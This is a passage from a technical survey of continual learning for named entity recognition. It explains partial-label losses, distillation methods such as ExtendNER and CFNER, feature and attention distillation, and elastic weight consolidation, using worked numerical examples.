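A labeller could also be trained on what the annotation really establishes. At step 2, the O on "Curie" means only that the word is not a location, so the correct label is either O or PER. Researchers had already used this idea to combine datasets. In 2018 Nathan Greenberg and colleagues wanted one labeller for several kinds of biomedical entity, but had separate collections of text, some annotated for chemicals and diseases, for example, and others for chemicals and proteins. Instead of treating every unmarked word as a non-entity, they trained the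 model to raise the total probability of all the label sequences that the annotation permits:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_{y \,\in\, A(X)} p(y \mid X)$$

Here $A(X)$ is the set of permitted sequences for the sentence $X$. In "Marie Curie worked in Paris" with only LOC annotated, "Paris" must be LOC and each of the other four words can be O or PER. That leaves 16 permitted sequences out of the 243 possible with three labels and five words.

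When a model scores each token separately, the probabilities of the permitted labels can be summed one token at a time. For "Curie", the permitted labels O and PER have a total probability of 0.08 + 0.72 = 0.80, so the loss is 0.22, compared with 2.53 under ordinary cross-entropy. The gradients become −0.02 for O, −0.18 for PER and +0.20 for LOC. A full-size update raises PER from 0.72 to 0.78.

Image segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of a picture, has an equivalent of O called the background. Cermelli, Mancini and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the Background for Incremental Learning in Semantic Segmentation*, pointed out that a background pixel may belong to a class from an earlier step or a later one, and they named the problem background shift. They made three changes to a standard method that combines cross-entropy with distillation:

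- The cross-entropy for a background pixel uses the summed probability of the background and all the old classes, which is the same sum as in the "Curie" calculation.
- The distillation compares the old model's background probability with the new model's summed probability for the background and the new classes. Otherwise the new model would pay a penalty for recognising objects that the old model took for background.
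- The outputs for the new classes start as copies of the old background output, which then shares its probability equally among the background and the new classes.

In the running example, the last change would split the old model's 0.95 for O on "Paris" into 0.475 for O and 0.475 for LOC. On "Curie", it would split the 0.10 for O into 0.05 for each, leaving PER at 0.90. The LOC probability therefore starts high on tokens the old model labelled O and low on tokens it labelled as entities.

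Cermelli's group taught a network 15 kinds of object from photographs, and then five more, one at a time. The photographs could contain objects the network would learn only in later steps. The table gives the final mean intersection over union, which divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover. Each row except the last adds one change to the row above it.

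| Training | First 15 classes | Last 5 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy and distillation | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| + background summed with old classes | 12.0 | 3.7 |
| + distillation that allows for new classes | 34.8 | 4.5 |
| + new outputs copied from the background | 35.1 | 13.5 |
| Joint training | 79.1 | 72.6 |

Accounting for the background shift greatly improved performance on the old classes, and starting the new classes' outputs from the background tripled the score on those classes. The result is still far below that of joint training.

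The same study includes a rough test of how much harm future classes do. In a second set-up, the photographs contained only old and current classes. When five classes were added one at a time, the score over all classes was 37.9 without future objects in the photographs and 29.7 with them. But when all five were added together, the version with future objects scored higher, at 69.0 against 64.7. That version used every photograph containing a new class, so it probably had more training material, which makes the comparison weak evidence either way.

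Summing the probabilities favours whichever permitted label is already ahead, even if it is wrong. In the "Curie" example, suppose that training on other tokens has shifted the word to 0.60 for O, 0.20 for PER and 0.20 for LOC. The model now gets the word wrong, but the permitted labels still add up to 0.80, so the loss is still 0.22. The gradients are −0.15 for O and −0.05 for PER, so the next update favours the wrong label. Greenberg's labeller was also trained on text annotated for the missing types, which could correct such mistakes during the same training, whereas a labeller that learns in steps has only the old model to correct them.

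Douillard, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *PLOP*, similarly argued that the summed loss is too weak a constraint to keep the old classes distinct. They replaced it with pseudo-labelling, in which each background pixel takes the old model's prediction as its label if that prediction is confident enough. On the same photographs, with five classes added one at a time, their method scored 54.64 over all classes, against 29.29 for their rerun of the method from Cermelli's group. They also changed the distillation, so the pseudo-labels may not account for the whole gain. When the five classes were added in a single step, the two methods scored almost the same, 70.09 and 70.08.

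## Distilling the old model's output probabilities

When a labeller learns in steps, its old annotations are no longer available, but the old model usually is. That model can give a probability for every old label on every word of the new text, including words the annotators marked O, such as "Curie". Distillation trains the new model to reproduce these probabilities while it learns the new label types. Researchers call the old model the teacher and the new one the student, terms that come from earlier work on making large models smaller.

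### Soft targets and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks to imitate the output probabilities, called soft targets, of a large network or a group of networks. These probabilities also rank the wrong classes, which an annotation doesn't do. For example, a network might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times its probability of being a carrot.

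Many of these probabilities are too small to affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided every score by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$p_e = \frac{\exp(z_e/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures flatten the distribution. Suppose a network, given a handwritten 2, assigns a probability of one in a million to 3 and one in a billion to 7. If 2, 3 and 7 are the only classes, a temperature of 20 changes the probabilities to 0.54 for 2, 0.27 for 3 and 0.19 for 7. The student trains at the same high temperature and uses a temperature of 1 afterwards.

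The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities $p$ and the student's probabilities $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_e p_e \log \frac{p_e}{q_e}$$

The distillation loss is zero only when the old model's distribution $p$ and the student's distribution $q$ are the same. Its gradient for each of the student's scores is $(q_e - p_e)/T$, which shrinks roughly as $1/T^2$ because a higher temperature also brings $p$ and $q$ closer together. When the student also trains on ordinary labels, Hinton and colleagues advise multiplying the distillation loss by $T^2$ so that the balance between the two losses stays roughly the same when the temperature changes.

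"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits in which a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained normally made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. When every 3 was removed from its training data, it misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias for the class "3" was much too low. Raising that bias by a constant, chosen using the test set, reduced those errors to 14. The smaller network had learned much of what a 3 looks like from the large network's outputs on other digits.

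The same paper considers a problem close to continual learning, in which a network starts from a general model's weights and then specialises in a few classes. It proposes that the network could keep its knowledge of the other classes by training on the general model's soft targets for them.

### From compression to forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, used distillation to add new tasks to an image classifier without its old training pictures. They first ran each new picture through the original network and recorded its probabilities for the old classes. They then added outputs for the new classes, trained those outputs alone until they settled, and finally trained the whole network on

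$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{old} + \mathcal{L}_{new}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{new}$ is the cross-entropy on the new labels and $\mathcal{L}_{old}$ measures the distance from the recorded probabilities at a temperature of 2. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in most experiments. Other reasonable measures of distance worked almost as well.

The new pictures replace the missing old ones, so the method should work best when the two are alike. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost on its old task.

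| Old task | New task | Plain fine-tuning | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (ImageNet) | Everyday objects (PASCAL VOC) | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Scenes (Places365) | Species of bird | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| Objects (ImageNet) | Handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 |

Distillation prevented about half of the loss in the first two cases and little more than a quarter in the third. Li and Hoiem had expected the third result, since digits are unrelated to the objects in ImageNet and matching the old outputs on them does little to preserve the network's behaviour on the old task.

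Text for a new label type is usually a better substitute for the old text, because it resembles that text and often contains old entities. Sequence labelling is harder in another respect, because old and new labels compete with each other, whereas Li and Hoiem's task-incremental setting had separate outputs for each task.

### ExtendNER

Monaikul and colleagues brought distillation to named entity recognition with two designs. One of them, AddNER, keeps a separate output layer for each step. On "Curie", the layer from step 1 chooses between O and PER, and the layer from step 2 chooses between O and LOC. The O annotation on "Curie" is correct for the second layer, where O means only "not a location". But the layers can disagree, so the model needs rules for merging their outputs. If one layer marks the start of an entity and the others give O, the model keeps the entity. If several layers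 mark an entity, it keeps the most probable one.

The other design, ExtendNER, has a single output layer that gains two outputs for each new type. Each token trains the model through one of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} \text{cross-entropy with the annotation} & \text{if the token carries a new label} \\ \mathrm{KL}(\text{old model} \,\|\, \text{new model}) & \text{if the token is marked O} \end{cases}$$

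The O annotation determines which loss applies but is never a target, so the target for "Curie" is the old model's 0.90 for PER, while the target for "Paris" is LOC. Monaikul and colleagues weighted the two losses equally and used a temperature of 2, which turns the old model's 0.10 and 0.90 into 0.25 and 0.75. At test time, a search for the most probable tag sequence rules out impossible sequences, such as those with I-LOC directly after O.

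The two designs scored within 0.1 points of each other on both datasets, so Monaikul and colleagues gave detailed results only for ExtendNER. They taught it the six most frequent OntoNotes types one at a time, using a random split and six different orders. F1 on the first type was 78.03 after the first step and 77.88 after the sixth, a difference well within chance. On CoNLL-2003, the score for a type rose by an average of 1.3 points from one step to the next, which they attribute to the extra text that came with each step.

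The ExtendNER experiments also included a model trained on text with correct labels for every type learned so far. Its F1, measured sentence by sentence, was only 0.24 points higher than ExtendNER's on CoNLL-2003 and 0.78 higher on OntoNotes. In these tests, the old model's probabilities were nearly as useful as an annotator's labels. The conditions were favourable, since the types were frequent and a random split leaves many entities of old types in each step's text. ExtendNER has scored much lower on other benchmarks.

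### Comparing a teacher with a student that has more labels

In the running example, the old model gives "Curie" a probability of 0.10 for O and 0.90 for PER, while the new model starts at 0.08 for O, 0.72 for PER and 0.20 for LOC. The KL formula requires two distributions over the same labels, and there are at least three ways to get them.

One way is to rescale the student's probabilities for the old labels so that they add up to 1, which gives 0.08/0.80 = 0.10 for O and 0.72/0.80 = 0.90 for PER. These equal the teacher's probabilities, so the loss is zero even though the student's probability for LOC is 0.20. The loss would still be zero if LOC's probability were 0.99, as long as O and PER kept the same ratio.

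Another option is to use the student's probabilities for the old labels unchanged. These are 0.08 and 0.72, which add up to only 0.80, so the loss falls as probability moves from LOC to the other two labels. The third option adds the new labels' probabilities to O, because the old model would have labelled a location O. The student's O then becomes 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28, compared with the teacher's 0.10.

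| Comparison on "Curie" | Student's O and PER | Loss | Gradient for O | Gradient for PER | Gradient for LOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled over the old labels | 0.10, 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old labels as they stand | 0.08, 0.72 | 0.22 | −0.02 | −0.18 | +0.20 |
| New labels added to O | 0.28, 0.72 | 0.10 | +0.05 | −0.18 | +0.13 |

A positive gradient means that training lowers the score. The last two comparisons both raise PER and lower LOC, which is what "Curie" needs.

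The middle row has the same gradients as the loss that adds up the probabilities of the permitted labels, but only because the student still has the old model's ratio of O to PER. Once the student's probabilities for "Curie" have drifted to 0.60 for O, 0.20 for PER and 0.20 for LOC, the summed loss favours O, as in the earlier example. Distillation with the old labels as they stand gives gradients of +0.50 for O, −0.70 for PER and +0.20 for LOC, which move the student back towards PER.

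The comparisons differ more on "Paris", which the old model labels O with a probability of 0.95. Suppose the new model has learned to give it 0.90 for LOC, 0.08 for O and 0.02 for PER. Using the old labels as they stand gives LOC a gradient of +0.90, which would undo the learning. Adding the new model's LOC probability to its O probability gives LOC a gradient of only +0.03, because the sum of 0.98 is close to the old model's 0.95.

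Cermelli and colleagues describe rescaling as the standard choice for images, but they instead add the new classes' probabilities to the background's. Their loss has to allow for new classes because they distil on every pixel, including those annotated with a new class. In 2015, Hinton's group used much the same sum to compare a full model with specialist models that put all the classes outside their speciality into one "dustbin" class.

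Descriptions published for named entity recognition are less exact. Monaikul's group includes the student's distribution over the old types in its formulas without specifying how to obtain it. Zheng and colleagues do not specify this either, in their paper or in the notes published with their code. In *Task Relation Distillation and Prototypical Pseudo Label for Incremental Named Entity Recognition*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) write that earlier methods used the old labels without rescaling. Zhang and colleagues give the same formula in their 2026 paper.

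ExtendNER applies cross-entropy only to tokens with a new label, which also points to that version, because only the KL loss can then teach the model that "worked" is not a location. The KL loss never changes the LOC score if the probabilities are rescaled, and it barely penalises the model for splitting its probability between LOC and O if the two are added together. Either way, the model could have labelled almost everything LOC with little penalty, and its F1 would have collapsed.

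The temperature is also uncertain. When Zheng and colleagues reran ExtendNER, they used a temperature of 1 for the old model and 2 for the new one. With these settings, and leaving LOC aside, the student matches the teacher's 0.90 for PER only when its own probability for PER at the ordinary temperature is 0.99, a PER-to-O ratio of 81 to 1. Most of the old model's doubt about "Curie" would disappear in a single step.

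Other designs avoid the mismatch. *Prompt Tuning for Few-Shot Continual Learning Named Entity Recognition* (2025) represents types by ordinary words, called anchor words, and adds anchor words for new types instead of enlarging the output layer. Like ExtendNER, it distils everywhere except on the newly annotated entities. *FSE* (2026) scores each type separately as a yes-or-no decision and compares the old and new models' scores type by type, so a new type does not take probability away from an old one.

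### CFNER

CFNER, by Zheng and colleagues, adds three things to ExtendNER. The most important is averaging over similar tokens. For each token that carries a new label, or that the old model classifies as an old entity, CFNER finds the three tokens whose features in the old model are most similar. It then replaces the new model's prediction for the token with a weighted average, in which the token counts for one half and each neighbour for one sixth.

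Suppose the nearest neighbours of "Curie" are "Pasteur", "Darwin" and "Brown", and the new model gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30 for PER. Their mean is 0.60. Averaging this with the new model's 0.72 for "Curie" gives 0.66, which training compares with the old model's 0.90. The loss is therefore larger when the new model has begun to give similar names lower PER probabilities. The gradient passes only through the prediction for "Curie" itself.

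The second addition is a confidence threshold, which limits the damage from the old model's mistakes. It starts at 1 and falls evenly to 0 over ten passes through the data. An old entity is included in the averaging only once the old model's confidence is above the threshold, and until then it gets ordinary distillation. For example, "Curie", at 0.90, joins in the second pass, and a token at 0.50 joins in the sixth. The schedule relies on the tendency of networks to fit correct labels before noisy ones.

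The third is a weight on the distillation loss that grows with the number of old types:

$$\lambda = \lambda_{base}\sqrt{\frac{C_O}{C_N}}$$

Here $C_O$ is the number of old types, $C_N$ is the number of new ones, and $\lambda_{base}$ is normally 2. When the 16 I2B2 types arrive one at a time, the weight rises from 2 at the second step to 7.7 at the last.

Zheng and colleagues removed the parts of the method in turn. The table shows average scores on I2B2 with one new type per step.

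| Version | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full CFNER | 62.73 | 36.26 |
| Without the growing weight | 61.65 | 35.86 |
| Without the falling threshold | 61.21 | 34.79 |
| Without either | 60.78 | 33.15 |
| Without averaging for old entities | 59.68 | 30.56 |
| Without averaging for new entities | 53.62 | 28.75 |
| Without any of these, which is ExtendNER | 42.85 | 24.05 |

Averaging alone raises macro-F1 from 24.05 to 33.15, about three quarters of the full method's gain. The growing weight and the threshold together add another 3.1 points. Removing just one of these two lowers macro-F1 by at most 1.5 points, which is less than the full method's standard deviation of 2.2 across five runs.

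Using more neighbours helped, but with diminishing gains. In a different schedule, which starts with eight types and adds two per step, micro-F1 rose from 65.48 with one neighbour to 69.07 with three and 70.69 with ten. Each extra neighbour adds computation, so the researchers settled on three.

The CFNER paper explains averaging in terms of causal inference. Rain and a sprinkler are normally independent, but someone who sees a wet pavement and knows the sprinkler is off can infer that it rained. The wet pavement is a collider, a common effect of two causes, and observing it links them. In CFNER the collider is a token's feature in the old model, which depends on the old training data and the new token. Holding this feature fixed should therefore link the old data to the new model's predictions. Two tokens almost never have identical features, so Zheng and colleagues approximate this with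 nearest neighbours.

The gain could have arisen even if this causal explanation is wrong, because the method smooths predictions across tokens with similar features in the old model, and a smoother classifier could well generalise better. The ablations vary the number of neighbours but not how the method picks them. Taking neighbours from the new model's features, or from an unrelated model, would have tested whether the link to the old data matters.

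The causal argument also assumes that plain training leaves the old data with no influence on the new model, because the effect of the inherited weights fades during learning. Probing experiments suggest otherwise, at least for pre-trained models, whose features often stay useful long after their output layers have failed. In the ablation on I2B2, averaging over new entities mattered slightly more than averaging over old ones, so part of the gain probably comes from learning the new types better.

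Zhang, Xu and colleagues' rerun on CoNLL-2003 supports this. After the second step, ExtendNER scored 82.90 on the old type and 58.89 on the new one, while CFNER scored 85.62 and 69.25, a larger gain on the new type than on the old.

Averaging also helps methods that do not use ExtendNER's soft targets. Adding CFNER's components to self-training, which turns the old model's predictions into fixed labels, raised macro-F1 on I2B2 from 14.76 to 33.43.

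### Relations between steps, and decomposed scores

Zhang and colleagues argued that ordinary distillation preserves old knowledge but hinders new learning, because it does not account for how old and new types relate. Their method applies distillation to every token, including those with a new label. On "Paris", the old model's target of 0.95 for O then conflicts with the annotation LOC. If the two losses have equal weight, the total is lowest when the new model gives LOC 0.50, O 0.475 and PER 0.025, so the correct label is only slightly more probable than O.

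Their remedy is a second distillation loss whose target joins the old model's probabilities for the old labels to the annotation for the new ones. For "Paris" the target is O 0.95, PER 0.05 and LOC 1, and for "Curie" it is O 0.10, PER 0.90 and LOC 0. A further loss, the self-entropy of the new model's output, rewards confident predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{se} = -\sum_e q_e \log q_e$$

The researchers tested both losses on the one-type-per-step schedule, in a system that also uses pseudo-labels. Without the relation loss, macro-F1 fell from 44.00 to 38.76 on I2B2 and from 53.56 to 47.49 on OntoNotes. Without the self-entropy loss, it fell to 41.32 on I2B2 and 50.27 on OntoNotes.

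According to its formula, the relation loss is identical to ordinary distillation on tokens marked O, since the new part of the target is zero. On tokens with a new label, it is ordinary distillation plus ordinary cross-entropy. At the researchers' weight of 0.3, it therefore only raises the weight of these two existing losses from 1 to 1.3, relative to the loss on the pseudo-labels. Either the method is very sensitive to that balance, or the code does something that the formula leaves out.

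It also leaves the near tie on "Paris" unchanged, because it strengthens both sides equally. The self-entropy loss may help because it favours outputs away from a tie, but it rewards confidence in wrong answers just as much.

Duzhen Zhang, Yahan Yu and colleagues proposed another refinement in 2023, called decomposing logits distillation (a logit is a score before the softmax). They split each score into a part that counts towards the label and a part that counts against it. A PER score of 2 could come from 5 − 3 or from 2.5 − 0.5, and ordinary distillation treats both the same. Their method trains the student to match each part separately, so it follows more closely how the old model reached its score.

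For images, *Continual Attentive Fusion for Incremental Learning in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) divides the distillation loss differently, into one part for the background and one for the other old classes. It reweights the two because the network otherwise largely ignored the old classes. Text labellers face a similar imbalance, since most words are labelled O.

### Copied errors and blocked learning

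The student learns the old model's mistakes along with its knowledge. Suppose the old model gives "Curie" in "the Curie temperature", a term from physics, a probability of 0.80 for PER. The annotation O is correct here, but ExtendNER uses the old model's probabilities for every token marked O, so training reinforces the error. Monaikul's group preferred soft probabilities to fixed labels partly because the probabilities pass on the old model's uncertainty, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

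Mistakes can also build up, because each new model becomes the teacher for the next step. If every model kept 98% of what its teacher could do, 71% would remain after the 17 updates needed to learn the OntoNotes types one at a time. Zheng and colleagues list this spread of errors among CFNER's limitations and describe its performance over many steps as still unsatisfactory. In their test of the confidence threshold, trusting the old model too early lowered the score. Micro-F1 on I2B2 was 65.25 when the threshold started at 0, which included every old entity the old model predicted in the averaging from the start, and 69.07 when it started at 1.

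Distillation can preserve only what the old model predicts on the new text. *GenCNER* (2025), a method that generates entities as text, performs significantly worse when the new text contains few entities of the old types.

Too much weight on distillation prevents the model from learning new types. Zheng and colleagues varied $\lambda_{base}$ on I2B2, starting with eight types and adding two per step.

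| Base weight | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.27 | 48.71 |
| 1 | 69.46 | 52.45 |
| 2 (default) | 69.07 | 51.09 |
| 5 | 64.40 | 46.65 |
| 10 | 54.12 | 40.66 |

Micro-F1 changed little for base weights between 0.5 and 2, then fell sharply at higher ones. The effective weights are larger than those in the table because the formula multiplies the base by the square root of the ratio of old to new types. A base of 10 becomes 20 at the second step, when the model knows eight types and is learning two, and about 26 at the last step.

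The table gives only overall scores, so it does not separate the loss on new types from any loss on old ones. In their image experiments, Li and Hoiem found that a very large weight sometimes lowered accuracy on both tasks. They suspected that it acts like a higher learning rate for the old task and makes training less stable.

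## Holding internal features and weights close to the old model

Output distillation constrains only the network's output. Two encoders can compute quite different features for a word and still lead to the same tag probabilities, so a new model can change a lot internally while its distillation loss stays low. Other methods keep the new model's encoder features or weights close to the old model's.

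### Matching features instead of outputs

Feature distillation runs each new sentence through both the old model (the teacher) and the new one (the student) and penalises the distance between their internal features. Both models produce the same number of features, so the method can compare them directly even when the teacher has two labels and the student has three.

Feature distillation also constrains the model more tightly than output distillation. Suppose each token's feature vector had only two numbers, and the old PER and O weights were zero for the second. "Curie" could then move from (2, 1) to (2, 5) without changing its old scores. Output distillation would allow this move, but feature distillation would penalise it, even if the model needed the second number to recognise locations.

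Hou, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing*, designed a method that later papers call LUCIR, for image classifiers that keep a few stored pictures of each old class. In their networks, the output weights of new classes grew much larger than those of old classes, which tilted predictions towards the new ones. LUCIR therefore scores a class by the angle between its weights $w_e$ and the features $h$, multiplied by a learned scale $\eta$:

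$$z_e = \eta \cos(w_e, h)$$

The length of the weight vector no longer matters. Zheng, Qiu and Ma found no such difference in length in their language model, so ignoring length may help less with text.

LUCIR also freezes the old classes' output weights and adds a loss on the direction of the features:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos(h_{old}, h_{new})$$

The loss is one minus the cosine between a picture's old and new features. If the features change from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the loss is zero, because they still point the same way. If they change to (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the loss is 0.04. If the old weights were not frozen, they could rotate together with the features, leaving every old score unchanged. A further loss requires each stored picture's cosine with its own class to exceed its cosine with the most similar new classes by at least 0.5, so a picture with 0.6 for its own class and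 0.3 for a new one adds a loss of 0.2.

*PODNet* (Douillard, Cord and colleagues, 2020) extended the matching to every stage of an image network. Each stage produces a grid of numbers for each of many filters. PODNet sums over one dimension of the grid, which is called pooling, and matches the sums instead of the individual numbers, so the new network can rearrange its activity along that dimension.

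In one study, a classifier learned 50 classes of small photographs and then 50 more, one at a time, with 20 stored pictures per old class. Average accuracy was 52.98% when only the final features were matched to the old model's. Also matching every intermediate value gave 52.34%, while matching the sums of those values over rows and over columns instead gave 57.98%. Matching every value raised accuracy on the oldest classes by 5 points and lowered it on the newest by 2. Matching the sums raised accuracy on the oldest classes by 7 points and lowered it on the newest by only 0.2.

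### Why LUCIR and PODNet struggled on text

Zheng and colleagues adapted both methods to BERT and ran them without stored examples, because their own method, CFNER, uses none. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over all steps.

| Method | I2B2, one type per step | OntoNotes, one type per step | I2B2, eight types then two per step | OntoNotes, eight types then two per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 13.81 | 10.85 | 23.54 | 20.05 |
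| PODNet | 17.14 | 8.36 | 26.08 | 25.85 |
| LUCIR | 31.31 | 21.11 | 46.94 | 55.58 |
| ExtendNER | 24.05 | 32.84 | 30.93 | 54.37 |
| CFNER | 36.26 | 42.22 | 51.09 | 60.52 |

PODNet did little better than no protection, and on the 18-step OntoNotes run it did worse. LUCIR beat ExtendNER in three of the four columns but lost badly in the longest run.

Zheng's group suggest that neither method distinguishes O from an entity type, so neither preserves the old knowledge in tokens marked O. LUCIR's margin loss could make forgetting worse, because the adapted version uses O tokens in place of stored examples. If it uses their labels as given, it treats "Curie" as an example of O.

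A further experiment supports this explanation for LUCIR. Replacing its classification loss with CFNER's treatment of O tokens raised macro-F1 with one type per step from 21.11 to 44.34 on OntoNotes and from 31.31 to 38.52 on I2B2. Both of the higher scores are about two points above CFNER's own, so constraining features seems to help once the O label is handled properly.

PODNet became too rigid to learn new entity types. In a 2025 rerun by Zhang and colleagues, it averaged 6.32 on new OntoNotes types, against 53.49 for plain fine-tuning. The O label cannot be the main reason for this failure, since a labeller that forgets because old entities are labelled O should still learn the newest type.

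The conditions were probably partly to blame. The adapted version kept the loss weights that Douillard and colleagues had used for small photographs, although they had used quite different ones for larger pictures. It also stored no examples and started from a single type. In PODNet's image tests, accuracy fell from 57.98% to 35.59% with 5 stored pictures per class instead of 20, and to 44.95% when the first step taught 10 classes instead of 50. Tying later models to the features of an encoder that has learned only one type probably hinders new learning, much as freezing such an encoder did in Monaikul's experiment.

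Hou and colleagues multiply LUCIR's feature loss by $\sqrt{\text{new classes}/\text{old classes}}$, which shrinks as old classes accumulate. Douillard's group follow them but use a factor that grows. With one new type and 17 old ones, the second factor is about 17 times the first. Zheng's group give only the base weight of 50, so it is unclear how strongly their LUCIR held the features in place during the last steps of the long runs.

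### Pooled attention distillation

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues applied pooling to BERT's attention weights, which have no equivalent in PODNet's image networks. Each of BERT's 12 layers has 12 attention heads. For every token, a head computes weights over all the tokens in the sentence, which determine how much of each one to mix into that token's features. Earlier studies had found that these weights reflect grammar and which words refer to the same thing, and both help in finding entities. Their method, CPFD, keeps the attention weights close to the old model's. It also distils the output probabilities and fills in missing labels with the old model's predictions.

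Let $\Delta_{k,i,j}$ be the change, from the old model to the new one, in the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $k$ of one layer. The strict loss penalises every change separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{strict} = \sum_{k,i,j} \Delta_{k,i,j}^2$$

The lax loss adds up all the changes within a head before squaring, so it compares one total per head:

$$\mathcal{L}_{lax} = \sum_{k} \Big(\sum_{i,j} \Delta_{k,i,j}\Big)^2$$

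CPFD uses an intermediate loss that sums over one dimension at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{mid} = \sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k \Delta_{k,i,j}\Big)^2 + \sum_{k,j}\Big(\sum_i \Delta_{k,i,j}\Big)^2 + \sum_{k,i}\Big(\sum_j \Delta_{k,i,j}\Big)^2$$

For a sentence of 20 tokens, the strict loss compares 4,800 numbers per layer, the intermediate loss 880 and the lax loss 12.

A two-word example shows what the pooling permits. Suppose a layer has only two heads and the text is "Marie Curie".

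| Head and token | Old weight on "Marie" | Old weight on "Curie" | New weight on "Marie" | New weight on "Curie" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, "Marie" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Head 1, "Curie" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head 2, "Marie" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Head 2, "Curie" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

All eight weights have moved by 0.2, so the strict loss is 8 × 0.04 = 0.32. The intermediate loss is zero because the sums it compares have not changed. In head 1, "Marie" still receives 1.2 in total and "Curie" 0.8, and in head 2 each still receives 1.0. Across the two heads, the weight from "Marie" to itself still adds up to 1.3, and the sums for the other three pairs are also unchanged. For each pair, the weight has risen by 0.2 in one head and fallen by 0.2 in the other, which the intermediate loss allows. If only head 1 had changed, the sums across heads would be different, and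 the strict and intermediate losses would both be 0.16.

The lax loss is zero in both cases, which points to a problem with its formula. Attention weights add up to 1 for each token, so a head's total always equals the number of tokens and the lax loss is always zero. The last term of the intermediate loss is always zero for the same reason. The code may pool something else. PODNet, for example, squares its features before summing, and with squared weights the total for head 1 would fall from 1.40 to 1.08.

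Zhang's group published this comparison in 2023 and repeated it in 2025 for SPT, an extended method that also merges old and new weights. The table gives macro-F1 on OntoNotes, averaged over 18 steps that each add one label type.

| Attention loss | CPFD (2023) | SPT (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate (the full method) | 54.12 | 58.02 |
| Strict | 51.83 | 55.55 |
| Lax | 50.12 | 53.76 |
| None | 48.94 | 51.67 |

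The losses rank in the same order in both columns, and the intermediate loss leads by more than the variation between runs. The lax loss is only one or two points better than using no such loss, as expected if it constrains very little.

According to the researchers, the strict loss makes the model too stable and the lax loss makes it too plastic. That explanation requires the strict version to have lost its points on new types, but these ablations report only the score over all types, so they do not show whether it did. The strict loss was clearly better than no such loss here, whereas exact matching in PODNet's image test was slightly worse than no matching.

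### Penalising changes to the weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, constrains the weights and leaves the features free. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) writes its loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{new} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{old,i})^2$$

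A penalty pulls each weight $\theta_i$ back toward its old value, and its strength is set by $F_i$, the weight's Fisher information. $F_i$ measures how much the old model's output probabilities change when that weight changes slightly, so a weight that hardly affects the old outputs can move freely.

To compute it, one takes the old data and lets the old model's own probabilities choose a label $y$ for each input $x$. The Fisher information is the average squared slope of that label's log-probability:

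$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

For an output weight that connects one feature, with value $h$, to the PER score, this is $p(1-p)h^2$ per token, where $p$ is the probability of PER. "Curie", at 0.90, contributes $0.09h^2$, a token at 0.50 contributes $0.25h^2$, and a word like "worked", at 0.01, contributes about $0.01h^2$. The weight matters most on tokens where the old model was undecided, because a small change in the score changes the probabilities most there.

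Many programs approximate this calculation. A common shortcut uses only the annotated label instead of averaging over all labels, which gives "Curie" $0.01h^2$ instead of $0.09h^2$. Another adds up the slopes of a whole batch before squaring, so opposite slopes cancel. On a sequence of five pairs of image classes, van de Ven measured 84.91% accuracy with the exact calculation, 83.28% with annotated labels only, 83.38% with the batch shortcut and 69.53% with no penalty. On handwritten digits, all the versions reached about 99%, but the batch shortcut needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation. A $\lambda$ copied from a paper that used a different version can therefore be badly wrong.

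*SLE-FNO* (2026), a study of continual learning in networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations, notes that a large $\lambda$ or large Fisher values, which hold weights more tightly to their old values, can slow later learning. The study uses a separate penalty for each earlier task, so training on the fourth task includes three penalties.

In both of van de Ven's tests, the network was told which pair a picture came from. The tests in *Fishers for Free?* (2025) also identified the task for the network. That paper replaces the Fisher information with squared gradients recorded during ordinary training. The squared gradients worked slightly better than the Fisher information, and both worked much better than penalizing changes to every weight equally. The researchers tested only task-incremental learning because the method performs poorly when the model has to choose among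 all classes, as it did on the ten handwritten digits.

The penalty does not put the scores of old and new classes on a common scale. The output weights for a new type have no old values to return to, so they can grow until the model predicts the new type everywhere. In sequence labelling, the new data also label old entities such as "Curie" as O, and the penalty only slows the model's shift towards that label with each training pass.

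### Merging the old and new weights

For a single weight, the effect of elastic weight consolidation is easy to calculate. Suppose the loss on the new data is a parabola with curvature $c$ and its lowest point at $\theta_{new}$. The penalty then moves the best value to

$$\theta = \frac{c\,\theta_{new} + \lambda F\,\theta_{old}}{c + \lambda F}$$

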